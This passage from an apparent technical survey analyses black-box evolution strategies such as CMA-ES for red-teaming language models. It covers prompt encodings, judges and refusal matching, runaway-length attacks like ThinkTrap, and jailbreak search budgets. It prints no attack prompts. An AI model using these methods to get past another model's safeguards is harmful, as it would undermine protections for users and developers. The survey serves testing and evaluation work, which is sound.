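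Partial ties cause a milder form of the problem. Suppose one prompt out of 12 triggers a failure and the rest score zero. That prompt gets a weight of 0.40, and the other 0.60 is split among the five prompts that the sorting routine happens to put next. Giving tied prompts equal weights would remove this source of noise, but it could not show which of the harmless prompts came closest to triggering a failure. The five-grade classifier that Angell and colleagues used would produce many such ties in a population of 12.

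The sample code in Hansen's tutorial has an emergency rule for plateaus, regions where neighbouring candidates get the same score. If the best candidate ties with the one 70% of the way down the ranking, the code increases σ, by 44% per generation with 20 coordinates. This eventually moves the search off a small plateau, but Hansen advises that a flat score is usually a reason to stop and redesign the scoring function. He suggests ending a run when the best score has not changed for 10 + 30n/λ generations. With 20 coordinates, this is 60 generations, or 720 evaluations.

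Noise also affects the ranking. According to Hansen, cumulative adaptation fails to find nearly optimal step sizes on very noisy functions. Suggested remedies are to use a larger population, learn C more slowly and move the mean less for a given σ. The first two require more evaluations.

### The price of learning a shape

The default population size is 4 + 3 ln n, with the logarithmic term rounded down, so it grows slowly, from 12 for 20 coordinates to 22 for 500. The matrix C grows much faster. It is symmetric, so it has n(n + 1)/2 free entries, which is 210 for 20 coordinates and 125,250 for 500.

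One generation cannot supply that much information. Hansen reports that a reliable estimate from a single generation needs about 10n effective parents, where n is the number of coordinates. For 20 coordinates, that is 200 effective parents, or a population of about 800. CMA-ES can use a small population because it combines evidence from many generations, but the learning rates c₁ and c_μ must be low enough to average out the noise. With the default formulas, both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n².

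The table shows the consequences for the version with positive weights. The fourth column gives the number of evaluations after which new steps make up 63% of C, a common measure of how long old steps influence such an average. The last column assumes 2,000 evaluations, the length of Shelar and Desell's runs on language models.

| Coordinates n | Default population λ | Free entries in C | Evaluations to renew 63% of C | Share of C renewed after 2,000 evaluations |
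|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 210 | 960 | 88% |
| 100 | 17 | 5,050 | 21,000 | 9% |
| 500 | 22 | 125,250 | 490,000 | 0.4% |

With 500 coordinates, 2,000 queries allow only 90 generations, and the cloud of samples stays almost round. Even 30,000 queries would replace only about 6% of the covariance matrix. At that size, CMA-ES is in practice a strategy with one step size for all directions.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic when only one direction matters. Steps in a consistent direction lengthen the path, so C can adapt to one long axis much faster than its learning rate suggests. Hansen and Ostermeier found that the number of evaluations grew in proportion to n on test functions of this kind, but almost in proportion to n² when the search had to keep relearning the shape. A tester doesn't know in advance which case applies to a given encoding.

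The computing time for the matrix hardly matters. Hansen estimates about 8 milliseconds per candidate for 500 coordinates on a Pentium 4 processor, far less than a language model takes to write an answer. The main limit is the number of scored answers, so a tester has to keep n small or restrict C. The usual restriction, separable CMA-ES, learns only the n variances on the diagonal of C. It can learn them faster, but it can't adapt to the diagonal valleys that motivated the method.

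Hansen and Ostermeier point out that choosing the shape of the mutations is equivalent to choosing a linear encoding of the problem. Given enough evaluations, CMA-ES can therefore correct an encoding that stretches or tilts the space of prompts. It cannot correct an encoding that places similar prompts far apart or different kinds of prompt in the same place, because no linear change would undo those errors.

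### Two close relatives

The cross-entropy method, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* applied to mathematics templates, also samples candidates, selects the best and fits a new distribution to them. It also serves to estimate the probabilities of rare events. For continuous search with a normal distribution, Hansen gives its covariance update as

C ← ((x₁ − m′)(x₁ − m′)ᵀ + … + (x_μ − m′)(x_μ − m′)ᵀ)/(μ − 1),

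where x₁ to x_μ are the selected candidates and m′ is their own average. CMA-ES measures the same candidates from the old mean m. The cross-entropy update therefore captures how much the good candidates differ from each other, while the CMA-ES update captures how far they lie from where the search was.

This small change has a large effect on a steady slope. Suppose a large population has a variance of 1 along the slope and the best third survive, which moves the mean 1.09 units. Measured from the old mean, the survivors have a mean squared distance of 1.47, so CMA-ES widens its cloud in the direction of improvement. Measured from the new mean, their variance is 0.28, so the cross-entropy cloud shrinks to about half its width. If that repeats every generation, the cross-entropy search stops about 2.3 units from its start, however long the slope is. CMA-ES can therefore travel to a failure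 region that the cross-entropy search would have to contain more or less from the beginning. Hansen adds that the difference can become marginal when the population and the initial variance are large, since the first cloud may then already surround the optimum.

*Integer Natural Evolution Strategies* (2026) describes natural evolution strategies as minimising an explicit objective, the expected cost J(θ), which is the average of f over a search distribution with parameters θ. For a normal distribution, θ contains the mean and the covariance. The gradient of J is the average over samples of f times the gradient of the sample's log-probability, so the strategy can estimate it from scored samples without any derivative of f. The strategy then multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when θ changes. The result,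 called the natural gradient, does not depend on how the distribution is parameterised.

*Theoretical foundation for CMA-ES from information geometric perspective* (2012) shows that CMA-ES follows an estimate of the natural gradient of expected fitness if it uses only the rank-μ update, applies one learning rate to both m and C, and weights each sample by its raw fitness instead of its rank. Standard CMA-ES differs in all three respects. Its evolution paths also combine information from several generations, while the gradient estimate uses only the current one.

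This view helps when the judge returns only pass or fail. The expected fitness is then the probability that a candidate drawn from the search distribution fails. That probability varies smoothly with m and C even though the score jumps between two values, so it has a gradient the search can follow. But the samples don't reveal the gradient's direction until at least one of them fails.

### Attacks on image classifiers

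Image classifiers are a test case with nearly continuous inputs, since pixel values are spaced finely enough that a Gaussian mutation needs little rounding to produce a valid image. An attacker adds a small perturbation to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. In the hardest version of the task, the attacker sees only the label, not the classifier's confidence, and looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

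A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so a full covariance matrix would have more than 11 billion free entries. *EvolBA* (Tajima and Ono, 2024) therefore uses separable CMA-ES, with a default population of 39. The search starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, moves it to the boundary between right and wrong labels, and then follows the boundary towards the original picture. It bases the step size on the remaining distance to the original, instead of using the usual rule, and halves the step whenever a move would restore the correct label. It also makes occasional jumps that mix in fractal patterns, because CMA-ES tends to settle in a local optimum. Tajima and Ono report that EvolBA found smaller perturbations than an earlier method did on images where that method had difficulty.

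*Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos, 2026) starts from the unaltered picture and scores each candidate by its distance from that picture, plus a large penalty if the label is still correct. At the start every label is correct, so every candidate gets the same penalty and only distance affects the ranking. Selection would then favour the smallest perturbations and pull the search away from the boundary it needs to reach. To avoid this, the attack suspends normal adaptation, keeping the mean fixed on the original picture and increasing σ by a constant factor each generation until a wrong label appears.

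They also save queries by using distance to the original, the part of the score that can be computed without calling the classifier. At first, the search queries only the candidate closest to the original. Once that candidate has crossed back to the correct label, the search queries about 30% of the population, and once most of those have crossed back too, it queries the whole population. This allowed 80% more generations within the same budget.

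Duwe and colleagues compared their attack with four others on 200 pictures per network, with 30,000 queries per picture. They added up the size of the perturbation over the course of each attack, so a lower total is better. On seven networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, their attack averaged 146,000, against 186,000 for the best rival. On four networks for CIFAR-100, a collection of much smaller pictures, it came third with an average of 41,000. The two attacks ahead of it, which estimate the direction of the boundary, averaged 32,000 and 36,000. A simpler CMA-ES attack with one parent and one offspring did slightly better than theirs on three of those four networks and far worse on the fourth.

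The results show that a population with a diagonal covariance can compete with specialised methods when only labels are visible. However, almost all of the measured work was spent shrinking a perturbation that already caused an error, and distance provided an exact, graded score for this. Finding the first error was easy, and the attack succeeded every time, because enough noise will make a classifier mislabel almost any picture. For a tester looking for a rare failure of a language model, finding the first failure is the harder problem, and larger mutations are much less likely to solve it.

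## Turning search steps into text

A standard evolution strategy mutates numbers, so the search needs an encoding that turns those numbers into text a chatbot can read. The encoding also determines how much a given step size σ changes the prompt. The same σ can leave a prompt untouched under one encoding and replace half its words under another. There are five main encodings.

| Encoding | What the search changes | What step size means |
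|---|---|---|
| Continuous prompt vectors | Numbers that go straight into the model | Distance between two vectors |
| Nearest-token decoding | Numbers that a lookup table turns into tokens | Distance, but the text changes only when a vector crosses a boundary |
| Probability tables | The chance of each token at each position | How far one update moves the probabilities |
| Word edits | The words themselves | The number of words changed |
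| Rewrites by another model | The whole prompt | The amount of change the instructions ask for |

Only the continuous vectors need more than a text interface.

### Feeding vectors to the model

A language model first looks up each token's vector, or embedding, in a table, and uses these vectors for all later computation. If testers can supply the vectors directly, CMA-ES can mutate a prompt by any amount, however small, without rounding it to real words.

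Sun, Shao and colleagues (2022), in *Black-Box Tuning for Language-Model-as-a-Service*, introduced this use of CMA-ES. They were not looking for failures. They wanted to adapt RoBERTa-large, a model that fills in missing words, to tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Their prompt had 50 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 51,200 numbers in all, which is far too many for CMA-ES. They therefore searched a small random subspace:

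p = p₀ + Az.

Here z is a list of 500 numbers between −5 and 5, A is a random matrix that stays fixed during the run, and p₀ is a starting prompt, usually made from the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. The approach relies on earlier findings that adjusting a few hundred numbers, spread at random over a model's parameters, can reach about 90% of full training's performance.

The search used a population of 20 and a limit of 8,000 calls, which allows 400 generations. Each call tested one prompt on the whole training set, so for a task with 32 training examples, 8,000 calls produced 256,000 answers. The interface also had to return logits, the model's raw scores for the possible answer words. Sun and colleagues calculated a graded error from these. When they used plain accuracy instead, the search did much worse, because accuracy on a few examples rarely changes.

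Averaged over seven tasks, the method scored 83.9, compared with 74.4 for tuning the same kind of prompt with gradients and 78.9 for retraining the whole model. Both prompt methods started from a pre-trained prompt on three of the tasks. The gradient method improved the training score faster when it searched the full prompt space, but Sun and colleagues suspect that it overfitted the small training sets. The advantage of CMA-ES may not carry over to searching for failures, because a prompt that triggers a failure does not also have to work on new examples.

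Covariance learning probably contributed little to the result either. With 500 coordinates and the default learning rates, 8,000 evaluations replace less than 2% of the covariance matrix. The choice of subspace mattered more. Among sizes from 100 to 1,000, the best was 200 on one task and 500 on another. Sun and colleagues note that a small subspace may not contain a good prompt.

The main obstacle to testing commercial models with CMA-ES is access, because public interfaces accept text and not vectors. A tester who can run an open model on arbitrary vectors can usually compute its gradients too, and so has less need for CMA-ES. The method would be useful if a developer let outside testers submit vectors but kept the weights private. Even then, a vector that triggers a failure may not correspond to any text a user could type.

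### ThinkTrap and the nearest token

*Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* describes an early search of this kind for adversarial prompts. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (2023) treats the word embeddings of a prompt as one long vector and searches it with two other black-box methods, one of them borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, combined CMA-ES in a random subspace with a decoder that turns vectors back into text, so their search needs only black-box access. The failure they looked for was an answer that runs on to the length limit and wastes computing time. One evaluation has four steps:

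1. Sample a candidate z, a list of 20 numbers.
2. Multiply z by a fixed random matrix to get 20 vectors, one for each token position.
3. Replace each vector with the nearest token in the embedding table of an open model.
4. Send the text to the target model and count the tokens in its answer, up to a limit of 4,096.

The entries of the matrix have a variance of 1/20, so a mutation with step size σ typically changes each coordinate of the vectors by about σ. The tester cannot see the target model's embedding table, so the search uses the open model's table instead. Li and colleagues argue that the embeddings of different models are similar enough for this. If they were not, the decoder would still produce usable text, but prompts that are close together in the search might have little in common for the target model.

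Answer length suits an evolution strategy because it can be used to rank ordinary prompts as well as those that cause failures. An answer of 900 tokens is closer to the limit than one of 300, so the search can favor the prompt that produced it. Many unsafe outputs have no such obvious measure of how close a prompt came to producing them.

Li and colleagues tested eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and the small Llama 3.2. On DeepSeek R1 they compared searches with 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 latent dimensions (the length of z), running 20 trials of each. As the number of dimensions increased, the answers first got longer, then shorter. More dimensions make more prompts reachable, but the search needs more queries to explore them. Increasing the prompt length had the same effect, and they chose 20 for both.

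The budgets ranged from 10,000 to 100,000 output tokens, and on four of the models the smallest was enough to produce an answer of more than 4,000 tokens. That leaves about 6,000 tokens for all the other queries. If ordinary answers averaged 500 tokens, this would allow 12 queries, which is one generation at the default population size for 20 dimensions. Even at 100 tokens per answer, it would allow only about five generations. CMA-ES can hardly adapt in so few generations, so much of the success at small budgets may come from the encoding, which produces odd strings of tokens from the start. Drawing z at random and decoding it in the same way would have tested this, but none of the four baselines did that.

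The paper's description of the algorithm also differs from standard CMA-ES. It gives the covariance update as

Σ ← w₁(z₁ − m′)(z₁ − m′)ᵀ + … + w_k(z_k − m′)(z_k − m′)ᵀ + εI,

where z₁ to z_k are the best candidates, m′ is the new mean and ε is a small constant. There is no separate step size, no evolution path and no memory of the previous covariance. Measuring from the new mean makes this a cross-entropy update, which tends to shrink the cloud even on a steady slope.

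The formula would work very badly with a small population. A set of k candidates can vary around its own average in at most k − 1 directions. With six parents, the CMA-ES default for 20 coordinates, 15 directions would have almost no variance after one generation. But Li and colleagues built their prototype on a published CMA-ES library, so their results probably come from the standard algorithm. A tester who programmed the search from the printed formula would be running a different method.

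### Steps that change nothing

Nearest-token decoding divides the space of vectors into cells, and every vector in a cell gives the same token. A vector e is closer to token a than to token b whenever

2e·(b − a) < ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²,

where a and b also stand for the tokens' embeddings. This condition puts a flat boundary between the two tokens, so each cell is a convex region with flat sides. The same holds for whole prompts, as Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They use a similar decoder to estimate how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive answers.

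All candidates in a prompt's cell produce the same text. If the target model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, the score is constant across the cell. If the model samples its answers, the score varies, but only at random, so the differences don't show which way to move. The encoding therefore adds plateaus to the search even when the judge's scores are finely graded.

The step size determines how many offspring leave the cell. If each of L tokens changes independently with probability q, the chance that an offspring decodes to its parent's prompt is (1 − q)^L. The table gives this probability for 20 tokens.

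| Chance that a token changes | Offspring identical to the parent | Offspring with exactly one new token | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 17% | 19.8 |
| 5% | 36% | 38% | 19 |
| 10% | 12% | 27% | 18 |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 10 |

If each token in a 20-token prompt has a 1% chance of changing, a population of 12 contains about two new prompts, and in 9% of generations it contains none. At 50%, almost every offspring is new, but little of what made the parent successful survives. Half the tokens remain on average, but a given five-token phrase stays intact in only 3% of offspring. The useful range lies in between, roughly where one or two tokens change at a time.

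Treating the 20 positions as independent is a simplification, because one list of numbers controls them all. If some mutations change many tokens and others change none, the share of identical offspring is higher than the table shows for the same average q.

Identical offspring can also cause errors in step-size adaptation. Suppose a (1 + 1) strategy uses the one-fifth rule and counts only strict improvements. At q = 1%, 18% of offspring differ from the parent, so the success rate stays below one fifth even if every new prompt is better. The rule then reduces σ, which makes new prompts even rarer. At q = 2.5%, about 40% of offspring differ, and half of those would have to be improvements to keep σ from shrinking.

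The link between σ and q also changes as the search moves. The squared distance from a vector e to a token t is ‖e‖² − 2e·t + ‖t‖², and the first term is the same for every token. Far from the origin the middle term dominates, so the choice of token depends almost entirely on the direction of e, and doubling all the numbers in z hardly changes the prompt. A search that drifts outwards with a constant σ therefore changes fewer and fewer tokens. ThinkTrap places its first mean at the origin, where all 20 positions decode to the token with the shortest embedding. Eshra and colleagues instead centre their vectors on the average embedding and match the vectors' variation to that of real tokens.

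Other discrete problems show how much plateaus depend on the encoding. In *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026) compared five continuous encodings of the same task, choosing fingers for piano music. They took random walks through each encoded space and recorded the fitness at every step. Neighbouring points had similar fitness under all five encodings, which differed mainly in how often a step left the fitness unchanged. An encoding can therefore look smooth partly because many steps leave the fitness unchanged. The fitness came from a fixed set of fingering rules, so the result does not show how smooth the scores of prompts are.

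Decoding runs on the tester's own computer, so the tester can deal with some of this without querying the target model. The search can discard a duplicate and draw again. The tester can also decode a thousand trial mutations, measure q for the current σ, and raise σ if too few tokens change. If the target model samples its outputs, duplicates can still be useful, because repeating a prompt helps show how often it causes a failure.

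### A floor for integer steps

The same problem arises in optimisation when variables must be whole numbers. The simplest approach is to run CMA-ES on continuous variables and round them before scoring. Hamano, Saito and colleagues (2022) explain in *CMA-ES with Margin* why this often fails. A variable's spread can become much smaller than the gap between whole numbers before the search finds the right one. All samples then round to the same value, so selection can no longer correct it.

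Their repair sets a minimum probability, called the margin, of sampling a different value. With N variables and a population of λ, the default margin is α = 1/(Nλ). Suppose a variable becomes 1 when its sample is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0.3, the threshold is five standard deviations from the mean, and the variable is 0 in about three of every ten million samples. With 40 variables and a population of 15, the margin is 1 in 600, so the method moves the mean to 1.38, which raises the probability of a 0 to 1 in 600. For a variable with more than two values, the method also adjusts the spread so that samples can move both up and down.

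Hamano and colleagues tested the method on six functions with 20, 40 and 60 variables, half of them continuous. It found the optimum in all 1,800 runs. An older fix, which adds random jumps to the whole-number variables, succeeded in 0 to 86 of every 100 runs, depending on the function and its size. But the new method was slower on the simplest function with 40 variables, where it needed about 8,000 evaluations, compared with about 5,700 in the older fix's successful runs.

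The floor must not be too high. When Hamano and colleagues set it to 1/√N, every run failed because the integer variables kept changing. *Convergence Analysis of Evolution Strategies for Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a simpler strategy. A larger lower bound on the spread keeps the integer variables from getting stuck, but it keeps producing wrong values after the right ones are found, which slows the search for the continuous variables.

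The default margin is also quite low for a search over prompts. It is 1/(Nλ) for N variables and λ candidates, so it guarantees an average of only one changed variable per generation. With 20 variables and a population of 12, about 92% of candidates would be identical if every variable had only this minimum chance of changing.

The more serious difficulty is that tokens have no natural order. A vocabulary assigns each token a number, but token 5,000 need not resemble token 5,001. The margin keeps a move to the next number possible, which helps if that move changes the score slightly and predictably. With tokens, the move leads to an unrelated word, and the search cannot use the scores along the way to tell which direction leads to a useful token. Sorting the vocabulary by meaning would not help much, because words resemble each other in many respects and a single ordering cannot represent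 them all.

Embeddings represent many kinds of similarity, but they make the margin harder to apply. An integer has one threshold below it and one above, while a token's cell can border many others, so the formulas for adjusting the mean and spread no longer fit. A tester could still set a minimum for the measured share of changed tokens, though this idea comes from the geometry, not from experiments on prompts.

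Margins suit the parts of a prompt whose values have an order, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem or the number of worked examples. *CatCMA with Margin* (Hamano, Nomura and colleagues, 2025) searches over integers, continuous variables and unordered categories together, so it could handle a template with several kinds of blanks.

### Probability tables over tokens

A search can treat tokens as unordered categories by keeping a table of token probabilities for each position in the prompt. It samples prompts from the tables, scores them, and makes the tokens in the best prompts more likely. In *CatCMA*, Hamano, Saito and colleagues (2024) recommend such tables for categories in general, because discretising continuous variables works poorly when the values have no order. Their method uses CMA-ES for continuous variables and probability tables for categories.

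CatCMA has a counterpart to the step size, called the trust-region radius, which limits how far one update can move the probabilities. The radius grows when successive updates point the same way and shrinks when they mostly reflect noise, much as σ does under cumulative adaptation. The method also has a floor. With N categorical variables and K possible values for each, no value's probability may fall below

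(1 − 0.73^(1/N))/(K − 1).

If every table has converged on one favourite value and all other values are at the floor, on average 73% of samples contain only favourites, whatever N and K are. The other 27% differ in at least one position, which is far more exploration than the integer margin guarantees. But with 20 positions and 50,000 tokens, a given replacement at a given position appears only about once in three million samples.

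Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, applied the cross-entropy method directly to tokens. They searched for ten tokens which, placed before a document, make its embedding more similar to that of a search query. The score was this similarity, so the experiment shows how the encoding works but does not measure failures of a language model. In each round the search draws 5,000 token sequences, keeps the best 1,000 and updates the probability of each token at each position:

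new probability = 0.45 × old probability + 0.55 × share of the best sequences with that token there.

The smoothing weight of 0.55 acts as a step size. A larger weight makes the tables settle sooner, which leaves fewer rounds for evidence to accumulate. With a vocabulary of 50,000, if a token appears in just one of the 1,000 best sequences, its probability rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 1,800. If a round never samples a token, the token's probability falls to 45% of its previous value, and after ten such rounds it has almost no chance of returning. The first round can sample at most a tenth of the vocabulary at each position, so luck strongly affects which tokens survive.

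Chang and colleagues prove that if the score is a sum of separate contributions from each position, the method comes close to the best sequence with high probability. The number of rounds then grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Their own score seems to be roughly such a sum. For most of the embedding models they tried, the ten tokens still worked when scattered through the document, but with OpenAI's model the success rate dropped to 6%.

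A sum of per-position effects is a much less plausible description of unsafe outputs. A request and the context that makes the target model accept it may each have no effect alone, and a table that treats positions independently cannot represent their combined effect.

The method also needs many evaluations. Thirty rounds used 150,000, which is 75 times as many as Shelar and Desell used in each run with a chatbot. Embeddings are cheap enough for this (one search cost about $0.21 with some commercial services), but long answers from a language model often are not. A search with 2,000 queries would try at most 4% of a 50,000-token vocabulary at each position. Probability tables therefore make more sense for a template with perhaps 20 alternatives for each blank than for free text.

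### Counting edits and asking for rewrites

A search can also mutate the words themselves and adapt how many it changes. To do this, it could adapt a method for whole-number variables from *Addressing Unboundedness in Quadratically-Constrained Mixed-Integer Problems* (2024). In that method, each variable has its own step size, which mutates by the log-normal rule but never falls below 1. The variable then changes by a random whole number whose typical size depends on that step size.

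For prompts, the step size would be an average number of edits k, with a minimum of one. The search should keep k as a fraction between generations. If the log-normal rule raises k from 1 to 1.17 and the search rounds it back to 1, adaptation never starts. The search could instead edit one word in 83% of cases and two words in 17%. Each offspring then differs from its parent by at least one real replacement. This removes the plateaus caused by nearest-token decoding, but not those caused by a coarse judge.

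A 20-token prompt with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about a million neighbours that differ by one token, and their effects on the target model vary widely. Adding "not" can reverse a request, while swapping one synonym for another may have no effect. Limiting the number of edits therefore only loosely limits how much the model's response changes, unless the search also restricts which replacements it tries.

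ThinkTrap's baselines included two searches that edit words. One was a genetic algorithm, and the other looked for the word that shortened the answer most and replaced it at random. ThinkTrap generally got longer answers at small budgets, although the genetic algorithm did better on Llama 3.2 at the very smallest. The comparison does not show that vectors are a better encoding than words, because the methods also differ in their search rules.

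Another language model can make larger changes to the prompt while keeping it readable, as in Shelar and Desell's search. The instructions to that model then specify the step size. *Controlling the Mutation in Large Language Models* (2024) applies this to computer code, asking a model to change only a given percentage of a program. It uses five increasingly strict versions of the instruction, the last of which states exactly how many lines the model may change.

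Asking a model for a certain amount of change does not guarantee it, and the amount of text changed may be a poor measure of the effect. In *ELMER*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) measured the effect directly. They asked a model to rewrite descriptions of trading strategies with a low, medium or high mutation strength. They then compiled each description into a program and counted how often the old and new programs gave different trading signals on the same market data.

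| How the rewriting model learned the three strengths | Correlation between requested and actual change |
|---|---|
| Labels in the prompt only | 0.018 |
| Training on examples with measured changes | 0.310 |
| Further training to prefer rewrites of the requested size | 0.824 |

When the model had not been trained on measured changes, the labels had practically no effect on the size of the changes it made. A self-adapting evolution strategy that relied on such labels would be choosing among step sizes that were nearly identical in practice. Trading strategies found with these labels also performed worse on new market data than those from a similar model without labels. The fully trained model made the search more efficient overall, but with a (μ, λ) strategy, a model that wrote code directly produced better average results on new data than the one that rewrote descriptions.

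The training used about 13,500 examples of mutations and 14,700 pairs of preferred and rejected rewrites, all with measured effects. For prompts, the equivalent effect would be how much the target model's answer changes. The search could record this without extra queries because it already collects the answers to parents and offspring. However, 2,000 queries would supply only a small fraction of that amount of training data. A tester could first train the rewriting model on data from an open model and hope that the same rewrites change the target's answers by similar amounts. If the target model samples its answers, the tester would also have to account for how much its answers to the same prompt vary.

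## How smooth the score is over prompts

An encoding determines which prompts are neighbours, but this helps a search only if neighbouring prompts have similar scores. Whether they do depends partly on the target model and partly on which score the tester chooses. The choice of score matters most before the first failure, when the search has only harmless outputs to rank.

### What different scores reveal before the first failure

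| Score | Differences it shows among harmless outputs | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no judge | None | Text |
| Refusal matching | Whether the target model refused | Text |
| Graded judge | How harmful the text looks, though most refusals score near zero | Text |
| Token likelihood | How probable a chosen wording was, even if it never appeared | Token probabilities |
| Output length | How long each answer ran | Text |

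Output length suited ThinkTrap, but it helps find only runaway answers. The other four scores can guide a search for unsafe text.

Refusal matching looks for stock phrases of refusal and counts every answer without one as a success. It can give a search an earlier signal than a harm judge, because a model usually has to stop refusing before it says anything harmful. But many answers that don't refuse are harmless. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) compared refusal matching with Llama Guard, a safety classifier, on 91,090 answers to harmful prompts. The two methods disagreed on about 9,650 answers, and in 92% of those cases refusal matching counted a success but Llama Guard rated the answer safe.

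Graded judges return a number, so they can in principle rank one harmless answer above another. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that several prompt optimisers raised a judge's danger score on several families of models, which suggests that a search can sometimes gradually increase such a score. Saglam and Kalogerias, who used OpenAI's moderation tool in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), point out that it scores how harmful the text is, whether or not the model complied. A refusal that repeats the harmful request therefore scores high. Even with Shelar and Desell's deduction for refusals, a refusal that starts at 0.40 still gets 0.34, which is higher than most ordinary answers get. A search could appear to make progress for several generations just by getting the model to quote the request back.

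Token likelihoods can reveal changes that don't appear in the generated text. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examined 658 rewritten prompts for which refusal matching had found no refusal, and calculated how likely the model was to produce one fixed refusal sentence. The average log-probability was −24.5 for the original prompts and −8.4 for the rewritten ones. Rewriting had made the sentence about ten million times more likely, but at roughly 1 in 4,300 it was still too unlikely to show up in a single answer. A search for failures could use the likelihood of a compliant opening in the same way, if the interface returns the probability of a wording the tester chooses. That likelihood is only a proxy for failure, because a model can begin by agreeing and then refuse, or fail in different words.

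Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, measured the risk of each opening instead of assuming it. For each prompt they took the 100 most probable first tokens, forced the model to begin with each one in turn, and sampled 100 continuations. If π(v) is the probability of first token v and h(v) is the share of its continuations that a judge counts as harmful, the prompt's failure probability is approximately

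π(v₁) × h(v₁) + π(v₂) × h(v₂) + … + π(v₁₀₀) × h(v₁₀₀).

One study tested 100 harmful requests on three open models, without any attack wording. For many requests, the most probable first token led to no harmful continuation. Among these, between 34.5% (on Qwen 3.8) and 68.1% (on Gemma 4) had some other first token for which at least half the continuations were harmful. Two prompts with equally clean answers can therefore differ greatly in how often other first tokens lead to harmful continuations, and a search needs such differences to rank prompts.

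The full measurement takes up to 10,000 generations per prompt, five times the 2,000 queries in one of Shelar and Desell's runs. Sampling five continuations for each of ten first tokens would take 50 generations per prompt, so 2,000 queries would cover 40 prompts. Zhou and Wang also built a search guided by a version of the measurement that takes less compute. On Gemma 4, its prompts produced harmful answers about 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of nine fixed rewordings. But they did not run the same search with a yes/no score, so the improvement may come from searching at all rather than from the finer score.

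### Selection on a plateau

Verel, Collard and Clergue (2007), in *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality*, define a fitness landscape as a set of candidates, a rule that says which candidates are neighbours, and a fitness for each. When failures are rare, a yes/no score puts nearly every prompt on one plateau of equal fitness. The table shows how often a generation of 12 prompts would contain at least one failure, and how many such generations to expect in 2,000 queries. It assumes each query fails independently with the same probability.

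| Failure probability per query | Generations with at least one failure | Expected number in 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 72% | 119 |
| 1 in 100 | 11% | 19 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.12% | 0.2 |

When no prompt in a generation produces a failure, all 12 tie and selection is random. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, the search gets some guidance. At 1 in 10,000, it will most likely use its whole budget without making one informative comparison between prompts, and no rule for adapting the step size can change that.

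Drifting can be worse than drawing fresh prompts, because neighbouring prompts may fail together. If drifting leaves the overall mix of prompts unchanged, the expected number of failures in the last row is still 0.2, but the failures may cluster. If they came in groups of ten, the chance of finding at least one would be about 2%, compared with 18% for independent draws.

Where a candidate sits on a plateau can still matter. Verel and colleagues studied the evolvability of candidates, for instance the best fitness among a candidate's neighbours, on a standard logic problem where the goal is to satisfy as many conditions as possible. Along random walks on a plateau, evolvability stayed correlated for about two steps with 16 variables and five with 64. Some parts of a plateau were closer to an exit than others, and a search could follow that trend. This would be difficult with prompts because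 the tester would have to score many neighbours of each candidate. With a yes/no judge and a rare failure, almost all of those scores would also be zero.

### Noise in the comparisons

Once failures start to appear, random sampling makes prompts hard to compare. Suppose one prompt fails 30% of the time and another 10%, and the search samples one response from each. The probability that only the first prompt fails is 0.3 × 0.9 = 27%, and the probability that only the second fails is 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%. The remaining 66% of the time, they tie. If the search breaks ties at random, it picks the prompt that fails more often 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

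Sampling each prompt several times and comparing the totals helps, but it uses up the budget.

| Samples per prompt | Better prompt wins | Tie | Better prompt loses | Generations of 12 prompts in 2,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 66% | 7% | 166 |
| 5 | 66% | 24% | 10% | 33 |
| 10 | 81% | 12% | 7% | 16 |
| 20 | 93% | 4% | 3% | 8 |

Compared with one sample, five samples make a right choice much more likely. They also make an outright wrong choice slightly more likely, because there are fewer ties. The best row depends on the search. A search may achieve less with eight reliable generations than with 33 fairly reliable ones, especially if its strategy averages many parents.

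Comparing two prompts takes far more samples when both rarely fail. If their failure probabilities are 0.3% and 0.1%, one sample from each gives a tie 99.6% of the time. With 2,000 samples from each, or 4,000 queries in total, the prompt that fails more often scores higher about 90% of the time. Unless the score is graded, a search can therefore rank prompts that fail fairly often, but not those whose failures are already hard to find by blind sampling.

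Sampling every prompt once and resampling only those that fail takes fewer queries. With 12 prompts that each fail 10% of the time, about 1.2 fail on the first try. Sampling each of those another nine times brings the total to about 23 queries, compared with 120 for sampling every prompt ten times. But a prompt that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of being dropped after its first sample.

Noise also inflates the winning prompt's score, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. If all 12 prompts truly fail 10% of the time and the search samples each ten times, the highest observed rate will average 27%. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, found the same effect when they optimised a mental-health chatbot's instructions over eight rounds of tests on users. Multiplying the measured improvements of the winning versions gave an estimated 29.4% rise in the share of users who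 came back the next day, which fell to 13.2% after a correction for selection.

Their correction pulls each measurement y towards the average μ of all candidates:

adjusted value = μ + b × (y − μ), where b = τ²/(τ² + s²).

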